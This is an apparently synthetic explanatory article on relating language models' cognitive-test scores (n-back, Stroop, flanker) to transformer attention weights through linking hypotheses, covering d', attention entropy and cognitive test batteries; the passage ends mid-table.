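# Linking a language model's performance on cognitive tests to its internal attention

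## Cognitive tests, transformer attention and linking hypotheses

Large language models are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. In the 2020s, researchers began giving them tests that psychologists had designed for people, such as tests of memory, reasoning and the ability to ignore distractions. Many of these studies only report scores, while others try to explain the scores by what happens inside the model. These explanations often involve self-attention, the operation that draws information from earlier text into the model's processing of the current text.

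A cognitive test score summarises a model's answers, and an attention pattern is a table of numbers from an intermediate step of the model's computation. A researcher cannot tell from the table alone which answers it is relevant to. To connect the score to the attention pattern, the researcher needs a linking hypothesis, a stated rule relating an internal quantity of a system to a measurable behaviour. The term comes from the study of vision.

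### What a cognitive battery contains

A cognitive battery is a set of psychological tests given together, each meant to measure a specific ability, which psychologists call a construct. One construct is working memory, the capacity to keep a few pieces of information in mind and use them. Another is fluid reasoning. Its standard measure is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a patterned grid.

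Psychologists can't observe a construct such as working memory directly, so they infer it from test scores, and partly from how those scores correlate. People who do well on one test of working memory should do fairly well on another, which is a good reason to give several tests instead of one. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, complained that researchers had built larger and larger suites of tests for language models but hardly looked at the correlations between them.

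A cognitive test isolates a mental process by comparing performance across conditions. In the Stroop task, which the psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, the examiner shows a colour word in coloured ink and asks for the colour of the ink. If the word RED appears in blue ink, the trial is incongruent, because the word conflicts with the correct answer, "blue". If the word BLUE appears in blue ink, the trial is congruent, because the word matches the answer. Someone who is slow at naming colours will be slow on both kinds of trial. Subtracting the congruent response time from the incongruent one removes most of that slowness and leaves the delay caused by the conflict, which the test is designed to measure.

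The n-back task works on memory. A person sees letters one at a time and reports, for each, whether it matches the letter n steps earlier. Suppose n is 2 and the letters are r, t, k, r. At the final r, the letter to compare is the t two steps back, which is the target. It differs from r, so the right answer is "no match". But there is also an r three steps back. That one is a lure: it repeats the current letter at the wrong distance. (Had the letters been k, r, t, r, the target would have been an r and the right answer "match".)

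*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) recounts from the human literature that people's performance falls steeply as n grows and that their wrong "match" answers cluster on lures. The clustering is informative because someone who falls for a lure has remembered the letter but confused its place in the sequence. Saying "match" to a letter that never appeared before is a different mistake, and an overall percentage correct doesn't separate the two.

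Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that experimenters design their conditions to decide between competing hypotheses, so a few conditions matter most for testing the theories. In any comparison between models and people, a model can match human data well on average but fail on the contrast that motivated the experiment.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

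A hit is a "match" answer on a true match, and a false alarm is a "match" answer on a non-match. Accuracy combines correct answers on matches and non-matches, so a model can score well just by favoring the more common answer. If a quarter of the letters are true matches and a model answers "match" at random on one letter in ten, it will get 70% right on average, even though its answers carry no information about the letters.

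Psychologists therefore prefer d' (read "d prime"), a measure of sensitivity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20, z(.80) is about 0.84 and z(.20) is about −0.84, so d' is about 1.68. The random answerer's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both .10, so its d' is zero.

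The formula comes from signal detection theory. Each trial produces some amount of internal evidence for "match", which varies from trial to trial because of noise. The evidence follows one bell curve for true matches and another for non-matches, and the curves overlap. d' is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. It does not depend on where the observer sets the cut-off for answering "match". Someone with a looser cut-off might score hits of .95 and false alarms of .50. That gives a d' of about 1.64, nearly the same as before, though accuracy on an even mix of trials has dropped from 80% to 72.5%.

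*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) reports an experiment in which observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs sat above or below the line through the outer two. When unsure, they guessed freely in one condition and always answered "up" in another. Answering "up" when unsure shifted the whole response curve sideways but did not change its slope, which indicates how finely the observers could discriminate.

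d' has limits of its own. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and a hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 sends it to infinity, so researchers pull such rates in slightly before computing. The pooling of all non-matches is a bigger worry for n-back. If one non-match in ten is a lure, and a model falls for every lure and for nothing else, its false-alarm rate is only .10. This is why Gong reports false alarms on lures separately.

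### Self-attention, step by step

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of positions, one for each token (a word, part of a word or a single character). At each position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. In self-attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In the models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

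The calculation takes place in units called attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value for that position. It then gives each available position a score by taking the dot product of the current position's query and that position's key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The usual design divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors.

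Next comes the softmax, which turns scores into shares. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

weight of position i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all positions j

These shares are the attention weights. Each is between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it.

In the 2-back task with the letters r, t, k, r, an attention head at the final r might give the three earlier letters scores of 3, 2 and 0. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the weight the current position can give itself.

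| Earlier letter | Score | Attention weight | Weight at temperature 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, two back (target) | 3 | .71 | .81 |
| r, three back (lure) | 2 | .26 | .18 |
| k, one back | 0 | .04 | .01 |

The last column shows the result of dividing every score by a temperature of 0.67 before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and sharpens the distribution, while one above 1 flattens it. Gong used 0.67 as one of the settings in an experiment on real models, so it is a realistic amount of sharpening.

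The head uses these weights to average the values. In the middle column, the average is mostly the value at t, but about a quarter of it is the value at the lure. A final learned matrix converts this average into the head's output.

A layer contains many parallel heads, each with its own matrices, weights and output. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 144 heads in 12 layers, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights on each trial, and a larger model produces many more. A researcher therefore has to say which tables count as the model's attention.

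Each layer adds the summed outputs of its attention heads to the vector already at each position, then adds the output of a feed-forward network that handles each position separately (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*). This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

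This design complicates the interpretation of attention weights in two ways. First, by the middle of the network, the vector at the position of t no longer describes only the letter t, because earlier layers have mixed in information from its neighbours. Weight on that position is therefore not the same as weight on that letter. Second, attention weights don't show what a head writes. Zheng and colleagues explain that a head's query and key matrices determine where it reads, while its value and output matrices determine what it writes. Only the query and key matrices produce the attention weights, so two heads with identical attention weights can write quite different things into the residual stream.

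Researchers often boil a head's weights down to one number, and a common choice is attention entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread:

H = − sum of (weight × log₂ weight)

For the weights in the middle column, the three terms are about 0.36, 0.50 and 0.17 (computed before rounding the weights), which add up to an entropy of 1.03 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all the weight were on one letter, and about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three positions, if the weight were spread equally over all three. An even split between two letters would give about the same entropy as these weights do. Sharpening with a temperature of 0.67 lowers the entropy to about 0.76 bits.

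Entropy does not depend on which position gets the weight. If the lure had .71 and the target .26, the entropy would still be 1.03 bits, though one would expect such a head to hurt performance on this task. Entropy also changes when heads are averaged. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), a study of sentences in which a nearby noun interferes with subject-verb agreement, adapted an entropy measure introduced by Ryu and Lewis in 2021 and computed it on the mean of all the heads in a layer. This is a legitimate choice, but it gives a different quantity from the entropy of any one head. For example, if two heads each put all their weight on a different letter, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit.

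### Two things called attention

Cognitive attention is the human capacity to select some information and suppress the rest. An influential scheme associated with the psychologist Michael Posner divides it into three functions. Alerting is getting ready and staying ready, as when a warning tone speeds up the response to what follows. Orienting is directing attention to a place or source, as when an arrow on a screen shows where a picture will appear. Executive control is dealing with conflict. The standard example is the incongruent Stroop trial, in which a person must name the ink color of a word that spells a different color.

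Orienting seems the closest match to self-attention, since an attention weight picks out a position. Executive control is harder to match. A low weight on the distracting item looks like suppression, but a transformer could also attend to the distractor and cancel its effect in a later layer, in which case the weights would not show the suppression. Alerting has no obvious counterpart in self-attention, because every head computes its weights at every position, on easy and hard items alike, and the weights always add up to 1.

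The n-back task also makes different demands on memory in people and language models. A person has to remember letters that have left the screen. Gong notes that a language model's input retains the whole sequence, so every earlier item is available at every step. Any limit on the model's performance must therefore come from retrieving the item or from using it afterwards.

Self-attention and cognitive attention may still be alike at some level, since two systems built from different parts can solve a problem in the same way. The shared name is no evidence of this, but it does influence how people think. Zheng and colleagues, who sort heads by four stages of human problem-solving, write that a head's role, "as its name suggests, is quite analogous to the functions of the human brain". Such a scheme can be useful even if that is not true. Whether the two kinds of attention have anything in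 common beyond the word is an empirical question, and answering it requires specifying what the likeness would be and then testing for it.

### Linking hypotheses, from the eye to the transformer

Vision scientists met the same difficulty much earlier. They had measurements of cells and people's reports of what they saw, but the two were described in different terms. In 1896 the German psychologist G. E. Müller proposed a set of axioms, to be accepted without proof, to connect them. One held that any equality, similarity or difference between sensations corresponds to an equality, similarity or difference in the underlying bodily process.

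The physiologist Giles Brindley was much stricter. In 1960 he argued that a hypothesis stated purely in physical, chemical and anatomical terms cannot by itself predict what anybody will report seeing. The prediction also needs statements that connect those terms to reports of sensation, which he called psycho-physical linking hypotheses. Yellott, Wandell and Cornsweet, in *The beginnings of visual perception*, quote his view that only one such general hypothesis was secure enough to belong to accepted theory. It states that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person must report indistinguishable sensations. For instance, two lights that have the same effect on all three classes of cone in the eye must look the same.

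The converse inference is not safe. Two lights that look the same may have affected the cones differently, because the nervous system may have lost the difference at a later stage. Morgan and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that equal sensations alone permit no direct inference about brain states.

The vision scientist Davida Teller worked out the logic of linking hypotheses in her 1984 paper "Linking propositions", reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). She defined a linking proposition as a claim that a particular mapping, or a particular principle of mapping, holds between physiological and perceptual states. The proposition "identical physiological states give identical sensations" logically implies its contrapositive, "different sensations imply different physiological states", but not its converse, "identical sensations imply identical physiological states".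 An experimenter who infers physiological states from behaviour can rely on the contrapositive if people can tell two stimuli apart, but has only the converse if they cannot. Teller did not want to abandon the converse. It had served colour science well, and she knew of no case in which careful use of it had led to a false conclusion, but she insisted that it was an assumption.

For a language model, Brindley's principle holds by construction, because identical numbers at the end of the network give identical probabilities for the next token. So if a model does better on 2-back than on 4-back, something inside it must differ between the two conditions. This inference is certain but nearly useless, because practically everything inside the model differs between them. If a model and a person get the same score, we cannot conclude anything about their internal workings without assuming the risky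 converse, that the same behavior implies the same internal state.

Useful linking hypotheses are specific enough to be proved false. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, singles out a testable form from Teller's work, in which people perceive X whenever a specified set of neurons is in a specified set of states. A version for transformers might be that the model answers "match" whenever a certain attention head gives the target more than a certain weight. Researchers can test this by looking for trials where the head exceeds that weight but the model doesn't answer "match".

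Specific links can also be quantitative. *Contextual Interactions in Grating Plaid Configurations Are Explained by Natural Image Statistics* tied the activity of a simulated visual system to people's detection threshold, the faintest pattern they could detect. The rule required that more activity mean a lower threshold, and two free parameters adjusted the shape of the relation. *A flexible readout mechanism of human sensory representations* describes a tradition of predicting people's choices from recorded brain responses, in which sensitivity (d') is computed from the brain responses themselves, as the difference between two responses divided by the spread of the noise.

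Movshon also had a doubt about linking hypotheses in general that applies to transformers. Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh had supposed that one set of neurons, the "bridge locus", forms the immediate basis of what a person sees. By 2013 anatomists had found at least two thirds of all possible connections between areas of the visual cortex. With so many routes for information to travel, Movshon thought the idea of a single decisive place was too ill-defined to be useful, even if it was not exactly wrong. A transformer similarly has many attention heads that all write into the same residual stream, so a hypothesis that links test performance to one head may assume a single decisive place that does not exist.

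Current research on language models uses the term "linking hypothesis" in a slightly different sense. Shah and colleagues use it for rules that map a *model's* output to a *human* measure. A common example is that the less probable a word is under the model, the longer people will take to read it. They warn that a close fit under one such rule may weaken or vanish under another, so a claim that a model resembles people always depends on the rule as well as the model. The same warning applies to rules that map a model's attention to its own answers. This is the older sense, similar to Brindley's, and the one that matters for explaining a test score.

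### From a score to its cause in three steps

Suppose a hypothetical paper reports that a model has a d' of 1.68 on 2-back and 0.90 on 4-back, and that its attention entropy is higher on 4-back. The paper concludes that diffuse attention limits the model's working memory. That conclusion combines three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

The fall in d' may reflect working memory, as claimed. But the model might instead have compared each letter with the one just before it, which is a different and easier task, or the prompt format might have hurt its performance. Attention measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations. A second test of the same ability, a change of wording, or a look at which errors the model makes can help.

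**From construct to attention quantity.** Working memory is a psychological construct, so a researcher has to choose which quantity in the transformer represents it. Candidates include the entropy of the attention weights and the weight on the target. These can differ greatly. In the invented head above, swapping the weights on the target and the lure changes the second but not the first. The researcher also has to choose which heads and layers to use, and whether to average before or after computing the quantity. These choices form the linking hypothesis. A researcher who tries twenty quantities and reports the one that tracks the test score has found a correlation that may well be due to chance, but has not tested a link.

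Attention entropy could rise as d' falls without either causing the other. Reaching four letters back is harder than reaching two, and that difficulty might both spread the attention weights and separately impair the answer. Changing the attention while leaving the rest of the model alone would test whether diffuse attention lowers the score. If it does, sharpening the attention, for example with a temperature of 0.67, should raise d' by a meaningful amount. When Gong tried this on real models, the gain was small.

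Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A test may be an excellent measure of working memory even though the chosen attention metric has no effect on the model's answers. Conversely, sharpening a head may substantially raise d' on a test that the model was passing by a shortcut. The researcher has then found a real cause of a score that does not measure working memory.

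## Choosing the tests and adapting them for a language model

Before examining a model's attention, a researcher needs test scores worth explaining. This means deciding which constructs to measure, which tests to use, which human data to compare against, how to turn each test into text, and how hard to make it. These choices determine much of what an explanation based on attention will have to account for.

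### Which constructs

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the broadest recent list of constructs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) It divides human cognition into ten faculties so that researchers can compare AI systems with people on each one. The faculties are attention, perception, generation, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Attention includes how much a system can focus on at once, its ability to stay on relevant information and ignore the rest, and the tendency of something new to draw its focus.

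These faculties overlap. The framework lists ignoring distractors under attention and "inhibition" under executive functions, but according to the framework, psychologists often count selective attention as an executive function. In *The Meaning of Attention Control*, Oberauer complained that attention control lacks a clear definition even in research on people. He proposed defining attention as the selection of mental representations for prioritised processing, and attention control as prioritising the representations relevant to the current goal. By that definition, the n-back task, which researchers usually treat as a test of working memory, also tests attention control, because a person who meets a lure must prioritise the letter in the right position over a matching letter in the wrong one.

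Burnell and colleagues deliberately rate a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so a system with no self-attention could score in the 99th percentile for attention. This is sensible for measuring progress, but we can't infer anything about attention heads from a score on their attention faculty without a linking hypothesis. Good tests of the faculty are also scarce. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they named attention among the five abilities with the largest gap in available evaluations and offered $200,000 in prizes for new evaluations.

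### Which tests, and on which models

To test whether attention explains a model's performance, researchers need tasks whose conditions differ in how much the model must ignore, or in how easily it can mistake a wrong item for the right one. Only some current batteries contain such tasks.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 language models 13 tests, including n-back, Stroop and the flanker task, in which distracting symbols appear on either side of the one that matters. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used seven tests: n-back, flanker, four tests of memory span, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person works out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes.

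Other batteries have different aims. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) uses seven experiments on learning and decision-making. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) introduces the NeuroCognition benchmark, built from Raven's matrices, card sorting and a search task called Spatial Working Memory. The largest collection, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), contains 258 experiments converted for language models, mostly on commonsense reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident.

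| Battery | Tests | Models | Human reference | Tests of distraction or confusable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues | 7 | 35 | Average person, used to scale the scores | None |
| de Langis and colleagues | 7 | 6, plus 3 reasoning models | Rough estimates from published studies | n-back, flanker |
| NeuroCognition, Haznitrama and colleagues | 3 | 10 | Published average for one test, reasoned scores for two | None directly |
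| CogBattery, Hou and colleagues | 13 | 54 | Data from each test's source study, by condition | n-back, Stroop, flanker, go/no-go |
| CogGym, Wu and colleagues | 258 experiments | 50 | Original data, with new participants for some | Not its focus |
| DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues | None yet | None yet | New sample of adults for every test | Planned under attention |

The choice of models also matters, because researchers can link test scores to attention only if they can record the attention weights. They can do this for all 54 models in CogBattery, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them with their parameters (the numbers learned in training). Seven of the ten models in NeuroCognition are proprietary. Outside researchers can send them prompts but can't see what their attention heads do, so only the developers can test whether attention explains those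 models' scores.

CogBench has no attention test, but Coda-Forno and colleagues drew a distinction in it that any battery needs, between performance (how well a model did) and behaviour (how it went about the task). In one of their experiments, a player pumps up an imaginary balloon, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it pops. Two versions of LLaMA-2-70 performed equally well, although they were at opposite ends of the risk-taking scale. This can happen because never pumping and always pumping until the balloon bursts both earn very little. The equal scores were a coincidence, so it would have been a mistake to explain them by a common mechanism.

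### Which human data

Ideally, people and models take the same test. Wu and colleagues come closest to this. They write each experiment once, in a shared format that holds the instructions, the items and the permitted responses. One program turns this file into a web page for people, and another turns it into a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the conversion, and a researcher compares it with the original experiment and sends back corrections until the two match. This takes about an hour per experiment. On the text experiments, the best model's responses accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average responses, while one half of the human data accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half.

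The human scores for most batteries come from older studies or are worked out by reasoning, and the source can change the conclusion. De Langis and colleagues estimated human accuracy on card sorting at about 77%, from a study in which people averaged 58.9 errors over 252 trials. None of their models scored above 53% with any prompt, and the team concluded that models lack cognitive flexibility. Haznitrama and colleagues did not test people on their version. They argued that a healthy person should make at most two wrong guesses before finding which of three rules applies, then give the five right answers that complete it, for a score of at least 5/7, or .714. Eight of their ten models beat this score on the easy text version, and the team concluded that models have good cognitive flexibility.

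The second group tested newer and stronger models, which probably explains much of the disagreement, and the two scores measure different things. Still, .714 is what a person who never had a lapse would score with bad luck. Real people do have lapses, and how they would score on this version is unknown.

Explaining performance in terms of attention also requires human data broken down by condition. CogBench rescales every measure so that 0 is a random player and 1 is the average person, which makes models easy to compare but hides which trials people get wrong. Hou and colleagues kept the conditions separate, and for Stroop, flanker and digit span they gave their models trial sequences that real participants had seen. But no one has tested people on the text versions, so any gap between models and people in CogBattery may come partly from the change of format.

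### What changes when a test becomes text

The most obvious loss in adapting these tests is response time. People do the Stroop and flanker tasks under pressure to respond quickly, and the main result is usually a delay of a fraction of a second. A language model has no comparable response time, so researchers instead use accuracy or the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Removing the time pressure can also remove what makes a task difficult. In the go/no-go task, a person presses a key for one colour and holds back for another, and the hard part is stopping a press that is already under way. People in CogBattery's human data pressed wrongly on 21% of the no-go trials, while its nine largest models, those with 27 billion parameters or more, made no such errors. This is weak evidence that the models have better self-control, because a model that answers in text has no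 half-started movement to stop.

The stimuli change too. On a Stroop card, the word is printed in coloured ink, and people are so practised at reading that the word interferes with naming the colour. CogBattery's version also contains a conflict, but between two pieces of text. The model receives the word and a colour label, and must report the label.

Text versions also usually leave the earlier items in view, which undermines tests of memory the most. In the digit-span test, a person hears or sees a string of digits and repeats it, forwards or in reverse. The longest string that people can repeat forwards, about seven digits on average, measures how much they can store. A language model has the digits in its prompt and only has to copy them, so its score can't be an estimate of storage capacity, as Hou and colleagues note about their own digit-span results. De Langis and colleagues found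 essentially perfect forward recall at 50 digits, the longest string they tried, but results like this don't support their conclusion that models have a larger working memory capacity than people.

The test still requires retrieval and rearrangement, and models perform these quite differently from people. In CogBattery, models repeated nine digits forwards correctly on 75% of trials, against 33% for people. When they had to reverse just three digits, they were correct on 61%, against 96% for people. Both groups were less accurate at reversal, but the average gap between forward and backward accuracy was .419 for models and .047 for people. De Langis and colleagues saw the same weakness with longer sequences, where their six standard models scored between 0% and 83% at reversing 15 digits.

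A test may not show the effect it was designed to measure if its items stay in the model's context. In the California Verbal Learning Test, people hear 16 words several times and recall more of them each time. CogBattery's models still had the list in their context, so they did not need to learn it. They recalled 13.5 words on the first round, compared with 7.2 for people. Over the later rounds, people gained about 1.5 words per round, while the models lost about 0.3.

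A researcher can't easily fix this by hiding the items. Sending an n-back sequence one letter per message doesn't help, because the earlier messages stay in the input. Deleting them would make the task impossible, because an ordinary transformer would have no trace of the letters.

Whether a model receives a test as text or pictures can affect its score more than the ability the test is supposed to measure. In the Spatial Working Memory task, a player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't hold one. On the easy level, Grok 4 Fast scored a perfect 1.000 with numbered boxes in text and .029 with a picture of a grid. Haznitrama and colleagues found that on the versions with pictures, it reopened an empty box 6 times in an average run and named a box that did not exist about 69 times. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it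 remembers where it has already looked.

Since so much depends on such details, it helps to write them down before running any tests. *S1CogBench* (2026), a benchmark of 24 tasks, specifies for each one the information visible at every decision, the legal responses, the feedback, the rules for resetting and stopping, and the unit of scoring. De Langis and colleagues created thirty variants of their prompts and averaged over them. On flanker and card sorting, a model's accuracy varied widely from one wording to another.

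### Same direction, different errors

CogBattery's n-back results show that a resemblance to human data can be misleading. Like people, the models answer "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matches. A researcher who checked only this contrast would judge the models human-like, and could easily assume that they make these errors because their attention heads attend to the wrong earlier position, where the lure is.

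Misplaced attention can explain why models do worse on lures than on ordinary non-matches, but it doesn't seem enough to explain their errors on the ordinary ones. A head that attends one place too far back on an ordinary non-match will usually find a letter that differs from the current one, which should produce the right answer. Yet in 2-back, models wrongly answered "match" on 32.8% of ordinary non-matches, compared with 7.1% for people. Thirty-nine of the 54 models made this error more often than people did. Leaving out the 16 models that gave nearly the same answer to everything only reduced the average gap from 25.7 to 23.8 percentage points.

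The models also barely distinguished true matches from lures. People's rate of "match" answers was .367 higher for true matches than for lures, while the models' rate was only .048 higher. Only three models did better than people on this measure, and all three write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Possible causes of the models' small difference include a general tendency to answer "match", comparing the current letter with any recent letter, and misunderstanding the instructions.

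In the Stroop task the direction again matched and the size did not:

| | Congruent trials | Incongruent trials | Incongruent trials answered with the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .976 correct | .925 correct | .042 |
| Models | .926 correct | .555 correct | .376 |

In the Stroop test, models got 44.5% of the incongruent trials wrong, and in more than four fifths of those errors they gave the distracting word. These errors suggest that the word interferes with the answer, an explanation that fits them much better than it fits the false alarms on ordinary letters in n-back.

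The results from larger models make it even harder to attribute both findings to weak attention. Among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, the excess Stroop interference relative to people fell from .320 to .043, with a 95% interval from −.031 to .142, so the data are consistent with no difference. The excess of false alarms in 2-back did not shrink: it was .351 in these models, and seven of the nine showed it. Nine models are few and the interval is wide (.095 to .644), but anyone who proposes a single attentional deficit would have to explain why the excess shrinks in larger models on one task but not the other.

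### The flanker task

The flanker task comes closest of the tests in these batteries to measuring selective attention in the ordinary sense. De Langis and colleagues used the letter version that Barbara and Charles Eriksen published in 1974. The model is given a row of 5 to 11 letters and responds to the middle one, with one reply if it is X or C and another if it is V or B. The surrounding letters call for the same reply as the middle one in a congruent row, such as X X C X X, and for the other reply in an incongruent row, such as B B C B B. The researchers also checked that no two letters shared a token, because a shared token could have stopped the model from treating the letters separately.

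On incongruent rows, the models answered 40% to 60% of trials correctly, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Even when a model answered correctly, it gave the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent rows.

Llama-3.1-8B got 47.1% of the incongruent rows right, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible replies. But it got 94.4% of the congruent rows right, and a model that guessed throughout would have scored about 50% on both, so the surrounding letters clearly had an influence. The 94.4% doesn't show that the model could find the middle letter, because any letter in a congruent row leads to the right reply. The model could have picked a letter from the row more or less at random and still done well.

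The text version adds the problem of finding the middle letter. A person can see which letter is at the centre of a short string, but a language model has to work it out for a row whose length changes from trial to trial. Some of the errors may therefore come from miscounting rather than from failing to suppress the other letters. The results of the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are compatible with this. A reasoning version of the same Llama model reached 91.0% on incongruent rows, and switching on reasoning raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.8% to 98.5%. Their written steps, which often ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens, included uncertainty about which position counted as the middle. A version of the test with the middle letter marked would separate counting errors from suppression errors.

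Hou and colleagues used arrows instead of letters and found a much smaller average effect. Conflict raised the models' error rate by .125 and people's by .059, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models' average includes many that were also unreliable on congruent trials, and a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. Among the 18 models that performed above chance on congruent trials, conflict raised the error rate by about .38. A small interference effect can therefore mean either good selective attention or an inability to do the task, and accuracy on congruent trials is needed to distinguish the two.

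### How hard to make it

The last choice is the range of difficulty. A test that every model passes or every model fails can't discriminate between explanations. Forward digit span is useless for this purpose because accuracy stays at or near 100% from 7 digits to 50. On the easy text version of Spatial Working Memory, nine of the ten models had perfect scores, while scores on the hard version ranged from .536 to 1.000.

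It is better to test at several difficulty levels than at a single well-chosen one. *A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models* describes five tests built this way, with 25,390 items generated by a computer program. Its test of selective attention, Controlled Distractor Injection, varies the number of distractors and records how performance declines as more are added. The idea is that a theory of selective attention should predict the shape of this decline in advance. The paper presents the design and leaves the models' scores to a later release, so the actual shape isn't yet known.

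The softmax rule from the previous section shows why the shape is informative. Take two invented attention heads that have to find a target among k distractors. In the first head, the target's score is 3 points above that of every distractor. Its attention weight is then

weight on target = e³ / (e³ + k)

so each added distractor takes away a little more. In the second head, one particular distractor has the same score as the target and is present from the start, while the others have scores so low that they hardly count.

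| Number of distractors | Weight on target, many weak distractors | Weight on target, one strong distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | .50 |
| 5 | .80 | .50 |
| 20 | .50 | .50 |
| 80 | .20 | .50 |

Suppose accuracy rises and falls with the attention weight on the target, which is itself a linking hypothesis. A researcher who tests only with 20 distractors will get the same accuracy from both heads and could fit either account to it. Testing at four levels of distractors distinguishes the accounts, because one predicts that accuracy falls steadily as distractors are added and the other predicts that it stays the same. The only free parameter in the first account is the 3-point gap, so the researcher can estimate it from one level and use the other three to test the account. A level with no distractors is also worth adding, since a model that fails there has a problem other than distraction.

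In n-back, the value of n plays the same role. CogBattery stops at 3-back, which gives two points, too few to show much of a curve. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2025) tested their best model up to 10-back. In the Stroop task, the researcher can lengthen the list of words, as Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) did in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*.

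A performance curve is hard to interpret if more than one thing changes along it. The hard version of Spatial Working Memory has 12 boxes and hides two tokens at a time, while the easy version has 8 boxes and hides one, so a drop in performance between them could come from either change. Distractors cause a similar problem because each one makes the prompt longer, and a model might do worse on long prompts whatever they contain. Replacing some of the distractors with neutral text of the same length would vary the amount of distraction while keeping the prompt length constant.

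## Checking that the score measures the named ability

A model that compares each letter with the one just before it will do badly on 2-back, whatever its working memory is like. Its attention heads may put almost no weight on the letter two back, because comparing adjacent letters doesn't require it. A researcher who blames poor attention would be explaining a working memory failure that never happened, so it is important to check what a score measures before looking inside the model. Researchers have already had a dispute of this kind over the n-back task.

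### A capacity limit of about three

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the n-back task, with 50 runs each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. In each run, they sent 24 letters one at a time, 8 of them matches, and GPT-3.5 replied "m" for a match or a dash for a non-match. Its d' fell steeply as n grew.

The researchers defined a model's capacity as the n-back level at which its d' drops to about 1, which gave GPT-3.5 a capacity of around 3. People's performance also drops markedly at 3-back. The researchers thought the model's decline might come from its architecture, and that its working memory might share some low-level mechanisms with human working memory.

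The figure of three depends on the cut-off, which Gong and colleagues chose by judging the overall difficulty of the task. Some of their results also fit poorly with a fixed capacity. When they told GPT-3.5 after each letter whether its last answer had been right, its d' at 2-back was no longer reliably above 1, so by their rule its capacity had dropped to about 2. In a spatial version, where GPT-3.5 had to track an X moving around a grid, its d' at 2-back was reliably above 1 on a 7×7 grid but not on a 3×3 grid. A limit on the number of stored items shouldn't depend on grid size. They suggested that items interfere with each other less on a larger grid, which is plausible, since an X returns to the same square by chance less often among 49 squares than among 9. If so, the score measures interference at least as much as capacity.

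### Which task is the model doing?

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis proposed instead that many models were not doing the n-back task. The researchers reused the same letter sequences but required the model to name the letters it was comparing in its reply, as in "k and r are different".

This change makes the errors much more informative. Suppose the letters are r, t, k and the task is 2-back. At k, a model following the instructions replies "k and r are different", while a model doing 1-back replies "k and t are different". In the original format, both would have replied with a dash and been marked correct.

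Hu and Lewis then measured which task's answers each model assigned the highest probability. They gave the model n-back instructions and presented three ready-made sets of answers, one each for the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back rules. For each set, they computed the average log probability that the model assigned to the letters named in the answers. A model that has understood 2-back instructions should assign the highest probability to the 2-back answers. They ran this test with the instructions alone and again with a demonstration, a sequence of 24 letters with the correct answers filled in.

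All eight models tested were perfect at 1-back, but they fell into three tiers at 2-back and 3-back. The second and third columns below give the share of letters the models named correctly. The last column comes from one model in each tier: Qwen 1.5 14B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Models | 2-back | 3-back | Most probable answers under 2-back instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | .09–.15 | .08–.22 | 1-back, even with a demonstration |
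| Middle: Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 | .51–.57 | .36–.43 | 1-back from instructions alone, 2-back with a demonstration |
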